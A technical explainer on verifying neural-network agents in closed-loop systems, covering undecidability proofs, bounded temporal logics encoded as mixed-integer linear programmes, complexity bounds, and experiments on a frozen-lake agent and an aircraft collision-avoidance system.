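| After the move right | 5 | 0.221 | 1 | 0.2 |
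| After the move left | 4 | 0.21 | 2 | 0.02 |

### How a continuous function can read a digit

A ReLU network can multiply by 10 and by 0.1, since both operations are linear, but it can't take the integer part of a number. The network computes a continuous function, whereas the integer part jumps from 1 to 2 when the input reaches 2. In a footnote to their own undecidability proof in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025) call the construction incorrect for this reason.

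The objection is right about Akintunde and colleagues' claim that their network computes the integer part of every number from 0 up to 3, but the proof doesn't need that much. The digits are always 0, 1 or 2, so after the multiplication by 10 the number lies between 0 and 0.222…, between 1 and 1.222…, or between 2 and 2.222…. The network only has to compute the integer part correctly on these three intervals, and its output can rise gradually from one integer to the next in the gaps between them.

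The network has two hidden layers with two neurons each. For an input x, these weights work:

- first layer: y₁ = ReLU(3x − 4) and y₂ = ReLU(3x − 1)
- second layer: z₁ = ReLU(1 − y₁) and z₂ = ReLU(1 − y₂)
- output: 2 − z₁ − z₂

| x | y₁ | y₂ | z₁ | z₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.21 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 0 | 2.6 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2.21 | 2.63 | 5.63 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |

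The last row is wrong because the integer part of 1.5 is 1. But 1.5 would need a 5 on the tape, so the error never occurs in a run. If the tape used all ten digits, there would be no gaps, and this construction would fail.

The system must also apply the right rule. Internal states and symbols are whole numbers, and the gaps between them allow a continuous function f to be 1 at one combination of state and symbol and 0 at all the others. For any w between 0 and 1, ReLU(w + f − 1) equals w if f is 1, and 0 if f is 0. The network can therefore compute the result of every rule, use this expression to set all but the applicable one to 0, and add the results.

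*The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (Schilling and Zimmermann, 2024) gives a second proof, which doesn't use decimal digits. The proof simulates a machine that has two counters and a numbered list of instructions. An instruction can add 1 to a counter, subtract 1 from it unless it is already 0, or jump to another line if the counter is 0. These machines can simulate Turing machines, so their halting problem is also undecidable.

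The state now consists of three whole numbers: the current line and the two counters. Let a be 1 if a given instruction is the current one, and 0 otherwise. An instruction to add 1 to a counter c becomes c + a, and an instruction to subtract 1 becomes ReLU(c − a). ReLU(a − c) is 1 exactly when the instruction is the current one and the counter is 0, so it can trigger a jump. Schilling and Zimmermann need only three inputs, three outputs, six hidden layers and whole-number weights. They can also use a single hidden layer, but this requires more inputs and outputs and seven rounds of the loop for each step of the machine.

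### Is the agent or the environment to blame?

In the first version of Akintunde and colleagues' construction, the agent outputs the same action in every state and the environment ignores it, so the environment alone determines what happens. A sceptic could object that the theorem shows only that complicated environments are hard to analyse, which has little to do with neural networks.

They therefore give a second version with the roles reversed. The agent's network computes the machine's next configuration and outputs it as its action, and the environment makes that action the next state. Schilling and Zimmermann use an equally trivial environment. So if the agent can be any ReLU network or the environment can be any piecewise-linear function, the problem is undecidable even when the other is simple.

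The construction needs at least one of the two to be non-linear. If both were linear, one round of the loop would be a linear function of the state, so the system would apply the same formula whatever symbol was under the head and couldn't follow one rule for a 1 and another for a 2.

The second version also links the theorem to older work on recurrent networks, which feed part of their output back in as input at the next step. A feed-forward network has no memory, but here the environment feeds the network's output back to it in every round, so the loop behaves like a recurrent network. Siegelmann and Sontag proved that questions about unlimited computations of recurrent networks are undecidable, using an activation function that is essentially a ReLU cut off at 1. Hyötyniemi later encoded counter machines in recurrent networks with ordinary ReLUs. Schilling and Zimmermann consider their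 own encoding useful mainly for teaching.

Hosseini and colleagues start from the same results. They check systems of one or more agents against full LTL, where each agent has a memory that it updates at every step. They prove that this problem is undecidable even for one recurrent agent that sees the whole state, an environment that copies its action, and the formula F (a₁ > c), where a₁ is the first component of the action and c is a constant between 0 and 1. Their systems include memoryless agents in deterministic environments, and full LTL includes the earlier formulas, so the earlier theorem, once its gaps are accounted for, already implies theirs.

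### The finite-precision objection

No computer stores a number with unlimited digits. A standard 64-bit floating-point number has about 16 significant decimal digits, so the decimal encoding could hold only about 16 cells on each side of the head. The counters are also limited, because above 2^53, about nine quadrillion, this format can't represent every whole number, and adding 1 may leave a counter unchanged.

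The Turing-machine encoding keeps all four numbers within a fixed range but needs ever more decimal places. The counter encoding uses whole numbers, but they can grow without limit. Restricting only the range or only the precision therefore leaves the problem undecidable, while restricting both leaves finitely many states.

The problem is decidable when there are finitely many states. If a deterministic system has N states, a path must repeat a state within N steps, and it then repeats the same loop forever. If it hasn't reached the target by then, it never will. If a state can have several possible next states, an algorithm can search the graph of states and transitions, as one can do by hand for the seven tiles the agent visits on the frozen lake.

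This answer is of little practical use for floating-point numbers. The standard cart-and-pole task has four state variables: the position and speed of the cart, and the angle and angular speed of the pole. If each is a 32-bit number, there are 2^128 combinations (about 3.4 × 10^38), and listing them at a billion per second would take about 10^22 years. Some systems allow shortcuts, but no known shortcut works for all of them, since a network with enough inputs can simulate the circuits of any computer whose memory fits in those inputs.

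Rounding can also change the answer. Consider a system that starts at 1 and halves its state at every step, with the target "the state is 0 or less". Over the real numbers, the state never reaches 0. In standard 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, the state becomes too small to represent and rounds to 0 after 1,075 halvings, so the system reaches its target. A proof about the real-valued model therefore may not hold for the program that runs on the robot, or vice versa.

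The theorem applies to verification over the real numbers, the problem Akintunde and colleagues set out to solve, but not to the onboard computer, which has finite precision. Engineers use real-valued models because a few inequalities can describe infinitely many states at once.

These proofs don't show that trained agents tend to behave like Turing machines. The decimal encoding is fragile because each time the system removes a digit, it multiplies the number by 10, along with any error. An error of one millionth grows to the size of a whole symbol by the sixth removal, so a gust of wind or an imprecise sensor would corrupt the encoded tape. The networks also have hand-picked weights, and nothing in either proof suggests that training would produce them.

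### What an unlimited horizon adds

Precision alone isn't enough to make the problem undecidable. Each state in the Turing-machine encoding is an ordinary finite decimal, and a computer can calculate the first thousand states exactly by using as many digits as it needs. If the question were whether the machine halts within a thousand steps, this calculation would answer it. (A step limit also makes the problem decidable with infinitely many initial states and a non-deterministic environment, though that takes more work.)

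Without a step limit, the computer can confirm in finitely many steps that a system reaches its target, if it does. If the system never reaches its target, the computer runs forever, and the engineer can't tell at any point whether a few more steps would have been enough. A problem is semi-decidable if an algorithm can confirm every "yes" in this way.

Schilling and Zimmermann show that reachability is semi-decidable, even with infinitely many possible starting points, for a class of environments that includes those switching between several linear rules. For example, a ReLU network maps a polyhedron, a set described by finitely many linear inequalities, to a finite collection of polyhedra. If the environment does the same, an algorithm can calculate the full set of states after one step, two steps and so on, and compare each set with the target.

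This result also limits safety checking, where the target is a set of dangerous states. An algorithm can eventually find every violation, but no algorithm can confirm safety for every safe system. If one could, running it alongside the search for violations would decide reachability, because one of the two would always finish. Any sound method for proving AG safe must therefore fail on some safe systems in this class.

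### One system at a time

Undecidability is a statement about a whole class of systems. For one system with a fixed initial state and a fixed target, the answer is either yes or no, so either a program that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" is correct. The hard part is knowing which, but for many systems an ordinary proof can settle it. For example, it is easy to prove without a general algorithm that the vehicle that drives one metre closer to its base at every step always arrives. In a more realistic case, Hosseini and colleagues prove that one of their trained agents keeps a pole balanced forever in a piecewise-linear model of the cart-and-pole task.

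For other systems, deciding whether they reach their target would mean solving an open problem in mathematics. Someone could build a network that tests the even numbers 4, 6, 8 and so on, and reaches its target if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. It would reach the target only if Goldbach's conjecture, which has been open since 1742, is false. A general algorithm for reachability would settle this and every other conjecture that a single counterexample could refute.

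Even for some fixed agent and environment, no algorithm can determine, for every initial state, whether the system reaches its target. This is because some Turing machines are universal, so they can run any program written on their tape, and in the encoding above that program would be part of the initial state.

### If everything is linear

If the agent and the environment are both linear, the encoding no longer works, but nobody knows whether the problem becomes decidable. Any weighted sum of the state variables, such as the distance from a line, has some value uₙ after n steps. In a linear system, each term of this sequence is a fixed weighted sum of earlier terms, just as each Fibonacci number is the sum of the previous two. The number of earlier terms in the formula is called the order of the sequence. It is at most the number of state variables, or one more if the system or the target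 involves a constant.

The system reaches the line if uₙ = 0 for some n. Deciding whether this ever happens is the Skolem Problem, which Luca, Ouaknine and Worrell (2026), in *Conjectural Decidability of the Skolem Problem*, describe as still open after many decades. Deciding whether the system always stays on one side of the line is the Positivity Problem. This is at least as hard because the Skolem Problem reduces to it, as *Positivity Proofs for Third-Order Holonomic Sequences via Differences Scaled by Rational Functions* (2026) notes. The reduction is short for whole numbers because uₙ is never 0 exactly when its square is always positive, and the squares also form a sequence of this kind.

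It may seem surprising that anything so simple should be difficult. Consider the sequence that starts with 0 and 1, and in which each term is the previous one minus twice the one before that:

0, 1, 1, −1, −3, −1, 5, 7, −3, −17, −11, 23, 45, −1, −91, …

Let the target be −1. The sequence reaches it at steps 3 and 5, then swings increasingly widely, up to 45 at step 12, and returns to −1 at step 13. It never reaches −1 again. This follows from a theorem about the equation x² + 7 = 2ⁿ that Trygve Nagell proved in 1948, and the swings alone are not enough to prove it.

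Skolem, Mahler and Lech proved that the zeros of such a sequence consist of a finite set and finitely many regular patterns, such as "every third step from step 2". An algorithm can compute the patterns, but no known proof of the theorem gives a step after which it can safely stop searching for zeros in the finite set.

Algorithms exist that solve the Skolem Problem for sequences up to order 4, but *Twisted Rational Zeros and Local-Global Principles for Linear Recurrence Sequences* (2026) lists order 5 and above as open. There can therefore be linear controllers for systems with only five variables that no known algorithm covers. The paper adds that researchers show other problems are hard by showing that solving them would also solve the Skolem Problem.

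Many practical controllers don't, however. Every such sequence is a combination of powers of certain numbers, its characteristic roots, and the roots with the largest absolute value dominate in the long run. According to Luca and colleagues, the problem is decidable for any order if there are at most three dominant roots. A stable controller brings the system to rest, so all its roots have absolute value below 1. If the target is a threshold away from the resting point, the constant in the threshold adds the root 1, which is then the only dominant root. The system eventually stays so close to its resting point that it can no longer reach the threshold, and an algorithm can calculate when this happens.

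Luca and colleagues also propose a stopping point for the general case. Let H be the largest of the order and the absolute values of the coefficients and starting terms. They conjecture that, except in sequences with small H or regular patterns of zeros, every zero occurs before step exp(exp(10 H log H)). They derive this from an unproven assumption about gaps between prime numbers. If the conjecture is true, an algorithm could decide the Skolem Problem by checking every step up to the bound. But for H = 12, the bound has more than 10^129 digits.

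## How does a step limit make verification decidable, and what does it cost?

A path of k steps contains k + 1 states. If the policy and the environment are both piecewise-linear, finitely many linear constraints describe how each state follows from the one before. An algorithm can write down these constraints for all k steps, add the requirement that the formula be false, and test whether a solution exists. The initial state is one of the unknowns, so the set of initial states can be infinite. Without a step limit, the algorithm would never finish writing the constraints.

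### The formulas of bounded CTL

The basic statements in Akintunde and colleagues' bounded CTL are strict linear inequalities between the components of a state, such as 2x + y > 3. Formulas combine these with "and", "or" and two temporal operators. EX^k φ means that φ holds after exactly k steps on some path, and AX^k φ means that it does so on every path. The other operators are abbreviations:

| Abbreviation | For k = 1 | For larger k |
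|---|---|---|
| EF^k φ | EX^1 φ | EX^1 φ ∨ … ∨ EX^k φ |
| AG^k φ | AX^1 φ | AX^1 φ ∧ … ∧ AX^k φ |
| AF^k φ | AX^1 φ | AX^1 (φ ∨ AF^(k−1) φ) |
| EG^k φ | EX^1 φ | EX^1 (φ ∧ EG^(k−1) φ) |
| E(ψ U^k φ) | φ ∨ (ψ ∧ EX^1 φ) | φ ∨ (ψ ∧ EX^1 E(ψ U^(k−1) φ)) |

A(ψ U^k φ) has the same definition as the last row, with A in place of E.

AF^k needs a nested definition because different paths may reach the target at different times. Suppose a van reaches its depot after one step on one road and after two steps on another, and always leaves at the next step. Every path visits the depot within two steps, so AF^2 depot is true. But AX^1 depot and AX^2 depot are both false, so "AX^1 depot or AX^2 depot" would give the wrong answer. EG^k also needs nesting, because one path might be safe after one step and a different path after two.

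The language has no "not", but one is rarely necessary, because a negation can be moved inwards past each operator until it reaches the inequalities. For example, "not on every path" means "on some path not". The negation of the strict inequality x > 0.6 is x ≤ 0.6, which is not strict.

The language allows only strict inequalities because the algorithm searches for a counterexample by passing the negated formula to a solver, and such solvers accept ≤, ≥ and = but not < or >. If the specification contained x ≥ 0.6, the solver would have to handle x < 0.6. In their earlier conference paper, Akintunde and colleagues suggest replacing x ≥ 0.6 with x > 0.6 − ε for some small ε. The solver then misses any violation smaller than ε, so a positive verification result proves only the weaker inequality.

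The restriction suits this algorithm, but decidability doesn't depend on it. A solver can also determine whether x can exceed 0.6 by computing the largest possible x and comparing it with 0.6, which is how Hosseini and colleagues check their inequalities. In practice, rounding blurs the distinction. Gurobi, the solver that Akintunde and colleagues use, works with floating-point numbers and by default accepts constraints violated by up to one millionth.

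### Writing the search for a counterexample as linear constraints

A mixed-integer linear programme (MILP) is a set of linear constraints over real and integer variables. A ReLU isn't linear, but it consists of two linear pieces, and a variable δ that can only be 0 or 1 can select between them. Suppose x = ReLU(z), and z is known to lie between l and u, where l is at most 0 and u at least 0. Four constraints then describe the neuron exactly:

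- x ≥ 0
- x ≥ z
- x ≤ u·δ
- x ≤ z − l·(1 − δ)

If δ = 1, the last constraint becomes x ≤ z. Together with x ≥ z this gives x = z, so x ≥ 0 implies z ≥ 0. If δ = 0, the first and third constraints give x = 0, so x ≥ z implies z ≤ 0. In each case the remaining constraint holds automatically because l and u are valid bounds. This is the "big-M" method, named after the large constants that switch constraints off.

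The constraints for a whole network are about as long as the network's description, with one binary variable per hidden neuron. The environment is described by b further piecewise-linear functions, one for each possible next state, where b is the branching factor. Combining the network with the i-th function gives the one-step constraints Cᵢ(s, s′), which hold exactly when s′ is the i-th possible successor of s.

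Some states may have fewer than b successors. Akintunde and colleagues fill the gaps with dummy states, mark them as invalid, and add "and this state is valid" to every inequality in the formula. This is correct for EX but not for AX, because a dummy successor fails every inequality and so makes AX φ false even if φ holds in all the real successors. Filling the gaps by repeating a real successor avoids the problem. Tile 9 of the frozen lake already has a repeated successor, because two of the three moves have the same result.

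The full check has four steps:

1. Negate the formula and move the negation inwards to the inequalities.
2. Add the constraints for the initial states, such as 0 ≤ x ≤ 0.5.
3. Chain copies of the one-step constraints, so that the successor in one copy is the starting state in the next.
4. Ask the solver for values that satisfy everything.

A solution contains an initial state that violates the formula. If no solution exists, the formula holds for every initial state.

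The check always terminates. Once every binary variable has a value, only linear constraints over real numbers remain, and linear programming can determine whether these have a solution. With n binary variables there are 2ⁿ combinations to try, a finite but often huge number.

### A system small enough to check by hand

Suppose the state is a single number x, which starts anywhere between 0 and 0.5. The agent is one neuron with output a = ReLU(1 − x), and the environment changes x to either x + a or x + a/2. Each step therefore moves x either to 1 or halfway there.

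The first formula to check is AX^1 (x > 0.6). Its negation is EX^1 (x ≤ 0.6), so the solver looks for values that satisfy these constraints:

- 0 ≤ x₀ ≤ 0.5
- a₀ = ReLU(1 − x₀)
- x₁ = x₀ + a₀ or x₁ = x₀ + a₀/2
- x₁ ≤ 0.6

Since x₀ is at most 0.5, 1 − x₀ is positive and the neuron outputs a₀ = 1 − x₀. The full move gives x₁ = 1, which satisfies x > 0.6. The half move gives x₁ = (1 + x₀)/2, which is 0.5 when x₀ = 0, so AX^1 (x > 0.6) is false. The half move gives a counterexample for every x₀ up to 0.2.

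The second formula is AX^2 (x > 0.6), which concerns only the state after two steps. There are four branches:

| First move | Second move | x after two steps | Smallest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| full | full | 1 | 1 |
| full | half | 1 | 1 |
| half | full | 1 | 1 |
| half | half | (3 + x₀)/4 | 0.75 |

No branch gives a value of 0.6 or less, so the constraints have no solution and AX^2 (x > 0.6) is true. This result covers infinitely many starting points, which no number of simulated runs could do. But AG^2 (x > 0.6) is false, because it also applies to the first step.

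Calculating only the smallest and largest value of each variable takes less computation, but it isn't accurate enough here. After the first half move, the bounds 0 ≤ x₀ ≤ 0.5 and 0.5 ≤ a₀ ≤ 1 place x₁ between 0.25 and 1, so a₁ = 1 − x₁ lies between 0 and 0.75. For the second half move, the method adds the smallest x₁ to half the smallest a₁ and gets a lower bound of 0.25, although the true minimum is 0.75. The two smallest values can't occur together, since a₁ is 0 only when x₁ is 1. The MILP keeps the equation that links them, so its answer is exact.

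Such bounds are still useful because they can fix binary variables in advance. In the example, 1 − x₀ is at least 0.5, so the neuron is always active and δ must be 1. In a large network, fixing many variables this way can eliminate much of the solver's search.

### One large programme or many small ones

The four branches above could go into a single MILP, with a binary variable for each choice of move, or into four separate MILPs. Akintunde and colleagues developed both versions.

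The monolithic encoding builds a single MILP. For EX φ, it adds b binary variables that must sum to 1, so the solver selects exactly one of the b successors. The constraints for φ appear only once and apply to the selected successor. For AX φ, φ must hold at every successor, so the encoding includes all b successors, each with its own copy of the constraints for φ.

The compositional encoding instead creates a separate MILP for each way of making the formula true. "φ or ψ" gives one group of programmes for φ and another for ψ, and EX φ gives a group for each of the b successors. The formula has a counterexample if any programme has a solution. The programmes don't depend on each other, so several processors can solve them in parallel, and the search ends as soon as one finds a solution.

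This makes the compositional encoding a good choice for finding errors that occur after a few steps. It can also help when the monolithic encoding has poor bounds. Suppose the agent on the frozen lake is on tile 5 and heads down. It may land on tile 4, 6 or 8. The compositional encoding uses a separate programme for each case, so the next state is exact in each one. The monolithic encoding needs bounds that cover all three cases, so the component for each of these tiles can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Those bounds include the impossible state in which the agent is on all three tiles at once, and they become looser as they pass through the network at the next step.

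The monolithic encoding should do better if its bounds remain tight and the property is true. The compositional encoding then can't stop early, because it has to rule out every programme. In the experiments, the compositional encoding was faster for longer safety checks on the frozen lake, while the monolithic encoding was usually faster for the aircraft system. The difficulty of a MILP is hard to predict, so an engineer may have to try both.

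Separate programmes are impractical for some formulas. If the negated formula contains AX (p ∨ q), each of the b successors can satisfy either p or q, so there are 2^b combinations. With AX^k there are 2^(b^k). For b = 3 and k = 3, that is 2²⁷, or about 134 million programmes. In compositional mode, the implementation avoids such cases by accepting only negated formulas without AX. This also lets it generate the programmes one at a time instead of storing them all in memory.

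### How the size grows

Let |S| be the size of the system's description, including the network. Akintunde and colleagues show that the monolithic MILP has size of order k·b·|S| if the formula passed to the encoding contains no AX, and k·b^k·|S| in general. With b = 3 and k = 10, a tree of possible futures has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 branches.

Which bound applies depends on the negated formula, so the operators trade places:

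| Specification | What the solver looks for | Copies of the one-step constraints for b = 3, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| AX^10 safe | One path that is unsafe after ten steps | 30 |
| EX^10 goal | An initial state from which all branches miss the goal | 88,572 |

If each state has three successors, following one path for ten steps generates 30 successors. Exploring the whole tree to the same depth generates 3 + 9 + 27 and so on up to 59,049, a total of 88,572. Refuting a claim about all paths can therefore take less computation than refuting a claim that some path exists, because a single bad path refutes a claim about all paths, while showing that no suitable path exists requires searching the whole tree.

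For the frozen-lake agent, whose network has 64 hidden neurons, the first check needs at most 1,920 binary variables for neurons, and the second needs about 5.7 million if each copy contains its own network. An encoding could share one network among the successors of the same state, but the second count would still triple with every step.

The way the formula is written also matters, because equivalent formulas can need different numbers of single-step operators. AG^10 safe abbreviates ten claims, from AX^1 safe to AX^10 safe, and working through them one by one takes 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 operators. In their experiments, Akintunde and colleagues used the equivalent formula AX (safe ∧ AX (safe ∧ …)), which takes only ten.

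This growth also affects the compositional encoding. For AX^10 safe, it replaces one programme containing 30 copies with up to 59,049 programmes containing ten copies each. It can discard a branch early if the bounds already exclude a violation, but in the worst case it must solve every programme.

### How hard the problem is in theory

Complexity theory measures how the difficulty of a problem grows with the size of the input. The results for bounded CTL use three classes:

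- **coNP:** every "no" answer has a short proof that an algorithm can check quickly.
- **PSPACE:** an algorithm can solve the problem with an amount of memory that grows only polynomially with the input.
- **coNExpTime:** every "no" answer has a proof that an algorithm can check in exponential time, and the proof itself may be exponentially long.

coNP is contained in PSPACE, which is contained in coNExpTime. A problem is hard for a class if it is at least as difficult as everything in the class, and complete if it also belongs to the class.

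Checking bounded safety, AG^k safe, is coNP-complete. It is in coNP because a "no" answer has a short proof: an initial state and a path of at most k steps from it to an unsafe state. An initial state with polynomially many digits always suffices, because any MILP that has a solution has one of polynomial size.

Verification is hard even for k = 1, so the difficulty comes from the network, not the horizon. Guy Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that determining whether a ReLU network can produce an output in a given set is NP-complete. Each neuron can be active or inactive, so 64 neurons have 2⁶⁴ combinations (about 1.8 × 10¹⁹). All known algorithms take exponential time on the worst networks.

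Full bounded CTL is PSPACE-hard because its formulas can alternate between "on every path" and "on some path". Akintunde and colleagues prove the hardness by translating each quantified Boolean formula, such as "for every value of x₁ there is a value of x₂ that makes this formula true", into an agent-environment system and a bounded CTL formula. Deciding whether a quantified Boolean formula is true is a standard PSPACE-complete problem.

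For example, the claim ∀x₁ ∃x₂ (x₁ ∨ x₂) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₂) is true because x₂ can always be the opposite of x₁. The state of the system has three numbers, which all start at −1. The first two hold the values of x₁ and x₂, with −1 for "not yet set", and the third will hold the number of satisfied clauses.

At each step, the agent points to the first variable that has no value, and the environment moves either to a state where that variable is 0 or to one where it is 1. After two steps, the system has branched into all four combinations of values. The agent then counts the satisfied clauses, and the environment stores the result. A ReLU network can do the counting because, for a clause whose literals have the values p and q, 1 − ReLU(1 − p − q) is 1 if at least one literal is true and 0 otherwise.

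| x₁ | x₂ | Satisfied clauses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each ∀ becomes AX and each ∃ becomes EX. The specification is AX EX AX (n > 1.5), where n is the third number and the last AX covers the step that stores the count. It is true because, for either value of x₁, some value of x₂ satisfies both clauses. For the false claim ∃x₁ ∀x₂, the specification would be EX AX AX (n > 1.5), which is also false. The same construction works for any number of variables, so an algorithm for bounded CTL could decide every quantified Boolean formula. The published proof leaves out the step that stores the count and uses an equality, which bounded CTL doesn't allow, but both errors are easy to fix.

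The coNExpTime upper bound follows from the monolithic encoding, whose MILP can be exponentially large. A solution to the MILP proves that the specification is false, and this proof is of the same order of size as the MILP.

The problem's exact complexity is unknown, but it lies between PSPACE and coNExpTime. With a single initial state, polynomial memory is enough, because an algorithm can explore the tree one branch at a time and store only the current branch. With infinitely many initial states, the algorithm must also find one that violates the formula. To violate a safety property, a state needs only one bad path. To violate a formula like EX^k goal, it must make all b^k branches miss the goal, and writing down such a state might take exponentially many digits.

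In these results, the k operators are written out in full, so the size of the input grows with k. If k were written in digits instead, a single path could be exponentially longer than the input. For example, a path of a million steps would need only seven digits to specify its length. The argument that puts bounded safety in coNP would then fail.

A step limit therefore makes verification decidable, and often solvable in practice, but it can still take a lot of computation. The hardness results concern the worst case for each system size, so a solver may handle a particular agent quickly if the bounds fix most of its neurons. But if some widely held assumptions about complexity are correct, no method is fast for every agent.

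### Bounded LTL for agents with memory

The encodings above assume an agent without memory, but a recurrent network's action can depend on everything it has observed. *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems* (Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues, 2019) handles this by unrolling the network. For a sequence of n inputs, it builds a feed-forward network with n copies of the recurrent layer in sequence, and proves that the two networks give the same output. A MILP can then encode the feed-forward network as before.

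The unrolled network has to carry each later input forward until the step that uses it. One version multiplies all the inputs by their weights at the start, and the other passes them forward unchanged and multiplies each one at its own step. Both versions get larger as the number of steps grows. The agent acts at every step, so checking ten steps requires unrollings of lengths 1 to 10. Building each one separately takes 55 copies of the layer.

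The specifications could require a condition to hold after k steps, or one condition to hold until another became true within k steps, but they could not nest these operators. The environment was deterministic, and there was only one agent.

Hosseini and colleagues remove these restrictions by proving that bounded LTL is decidable for systems of several agents with memory in a non-deterministic environment. They treat the agents' memories as part of the state and pass them from one step to the next, instead of unrolling each network from the beginning. The number of variables then grows only linearly. If one set of constraints needs m variables, the constraints for step t need at most (t + 1)·m.

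Their proof breaks a bounded formula into statements about single steps and checks each one separately, which isn't enough for formulas with "or". In the small system above, x is either 1 or at most 0.75 after one step, so every path satisfies X (x > 0.9) ∨ X (x < 0.8). But some paths violate the first part and others violate the second, so each part fails when checked on its own. The theorem is still correct, because one MILP can describe a single path together with the negation of the whole formula.

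An LTL formula describes single paths, so a counterexample is always one path, and the encoding never needs to copy the tree. This gives bounded LTL two advantages over bounded CTL. First, the argument that places bounded safety in coNP also works for bounded LTL, provided that the formula spells out its steps. Second, the environment may have infinitely many next states, such as one for every wind strength between two limits, because the solver can treat the wind as another unknown. Bounded CTL needs a finite b because AX requires a copy for every successor. For example, the aircraft model uses three accelerations in place of a continuous range, which for some advisories runs from g/4 to g/3, where g is the acceleration due to gravity.

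Hosseini and colleagues first try to settle a formula with bounds alone and turn to the exact MILP if that fails. They illustrate the difference with a network whose memory z starts at 0 and whose inputs x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1. At each step, z becomes ReLU(y₁ − y₂ + z), where y₁ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁) and y₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂).

Simple bounds allow y₁ to be 1 while y₂ is 0, so the upper bound on z grows by 1 at each step. These bounds prove z ≤ 2 after two steps but not after three, even though y₂ is never smaller than y₁ and z stays at 0 forever. The exact encoding keeps the connection between y₁ and y₂ and also proves z ≤ 2 after three steps. Bounds can still simplify this encoding by showing that x₁ + x₂ is never negative, so a plain sum can replace the second ReLU.

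Both methods require piecewise-linear systems. The environments in the experiments, such as the cart-and-pole task, involve sines and cosines, so Hosseini and colleagues replace these with piecewise-linear approximations. As a result, the answer is exact only for the approximate model.

### Bounded strategic logic for several agents

When a system has several agents, an engineer may want to know what one of them can achieve whatever the others do. "On some path, the aircraft avoid each other" is too weak if it depends on the other pilot's cooperation, and "on every path" is too strong if it includes paths where one's own pilot chooses badly. *Verifying Strategic Abilities of Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2020) develops a bounded logic for such questions, based on alternating-time temporal logic (ATL*).

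The logic's two operators refer to a group of agents Γ. ⟪Γ⟫X^k φ means that the group can bring about φ at step k, and ⟦Γ⟧X^k φ means that it can't prevent φ at step k. If Γ contains all the agents and the environment, the operators become EX^k and AX^k, so the logic includes the temporal operators of bounded CTL.

The agents in this work perceive their surroundings with a neural network, and ordinary program rules determine which actions are available. In the main example, two aircraft each have a collision-avoidance system, and each pilot can choose between two accelerations at every step. The formula ⟪own⟫X^k safe means that the first pilot can ensure a safe distance after k steps, whatever the second pilot does.

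The encodings extend those for bounded CTL. To check whether a group can bring about an outcome, the solver selects one joint action for the group, and the MILP includes a copy of the remaining formula for every possible response by the other agents. For the two aircraft, there are two copies after one step and 2^k after k steps.

In general, the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. If four agents and an environment each have three choices, there are 3⁵ = 243 joint actions at every step. Three steps give 243³ = 14,348,907 possible sequences, and in the worst case the encoding must include them all.

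The problem is nevertheless PSPACE-hard and in coNExpTime, the same known bounds as for bounded CTL with one agent. Akintunde and colleagues leave open whether searching only initial states of polynomial size is enough. If it is, the problem is PSPACE-complete.

A positive answer to ⟪own⟫X^k safe doesn't guarantee that the pilot could carry out the safe strategy. The pilot in the model knows only the aircraft's own climb rate and the last advisory, but the definition of a strategy allows an agent to act differently in two situations that look the same to it. The strategy may therefore depend on the other aircraft's climb rate, which the pilot can't see.

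## How many steps ahead can bounded checks look in practice, and what do they miss?

Researchers have used exact encodings to check neural agents for about ten steps. With tools that allow some error, they have attempted around 50. The amount of behaviour this covers depends on the task, because one step can represent a second of flight or a fiftieth of a second of a simulated moon landing.

### Ten steps on the frozen lake

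Akintunde and colleagues implemented the monolithic encoding (one large MILP) and the compositional encoding (many small ones) in a tool called VENMAS. They ran it on a desktop computer with 16 GB of memory and a one-hour limit per check. They tested two specifications on the frozen-lake agent for each k from 1 to 10. The first requires every path to avoid the holes for k steps. The second also requires the agent to be on the goal tile at step k. The table gives some of the times in seconds.

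| Steps (k) | Safe, monolithic | Safe, compositional | Safe and at the goal, monolithic | Safe and at the goal, compositional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 1.67 | 0.18 | 0.58 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 241 | 1.16 | 2.75 | 0.29 |
| 8 | 3,476 | 10.3 | 8.70 | 0.35 |
| 9 | over 3,600 | 32.5 | 5.29 | 0.36 |
| 10 | over 3,600 | 111 | 31.0 | 0.38 |

The agent was safe for every k. From k = 7 onwards, each extra step roughly tripled the time of the compositional safety check, as expected when every state has three possible successors. The bounds on the state variables were enough to rule out a violation on every branch, so the solver wasn't needed. The tool spent the 111 seconds going through a tree of 59,049 ten-step paths and discarding them. Running eight processes in parallel didn't help, because there were no programmes left for them to solve.

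At this rate, a check of 13 steps would take about an hour and one of 20 steps at least 76 days. These experiments date from 2021, and computers and solvers have improved since. But if the time triples with each step, a machine ten times as fast can check only about two more steps in the same time.

Most of the 59,049 paths pass through the same few tiles, so a search that recorded the tiles it had visited would finish almost immediately. But the MILP method is meant for systems with infinitely many states, where paths rarely reach exactly the same state. The lake is therefore a harder test for this method than for an ordinary model checker.

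The second specification was false for every k, and the compositional method found a counterexample in less than half a second each time. We can learn little about the agent's training from these counterexamples, because no policy can guarantee reaching the goal by a deadline on this lake.

### Ten seconds of an aircraft encounter

The second experiment concerns VerticalCAS, an aircraft collision-avoidance system that gives a pilot one of nine advisories every second, such as "do not descend". It consists of nine networks, one for each possible previous advisory, each with five hidden layers of 20 units. A near mid-air collision occurs when two aircraft are less than 100 feet apart vertically and less than 500 feet apart horizontally.

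In the test encounter, the other aircraft is 129 to 133 feet below the pilot's aircraft, which is descending towards it. They will lose horizontal separation in 25 seconds. Akintunde and colleagues tried twelve descent rates, from 19.5 to 43.5 feet per second. For each rate, they checked whether the vertical separation would be above 100 feet after exactly k seconds, whichever of the three modelled accelerations the pilot chose each time. The table gives the times for k = 10, in seconds.

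| Descent rate (feet per second) | Monolithic | Compositional, in parallel |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | 0.48 | 171 |
| 28.5 | 1.95 | 172 |
| 37.5 | 2.66 | 181 |
| 39.0 | 67.8 | 563 |
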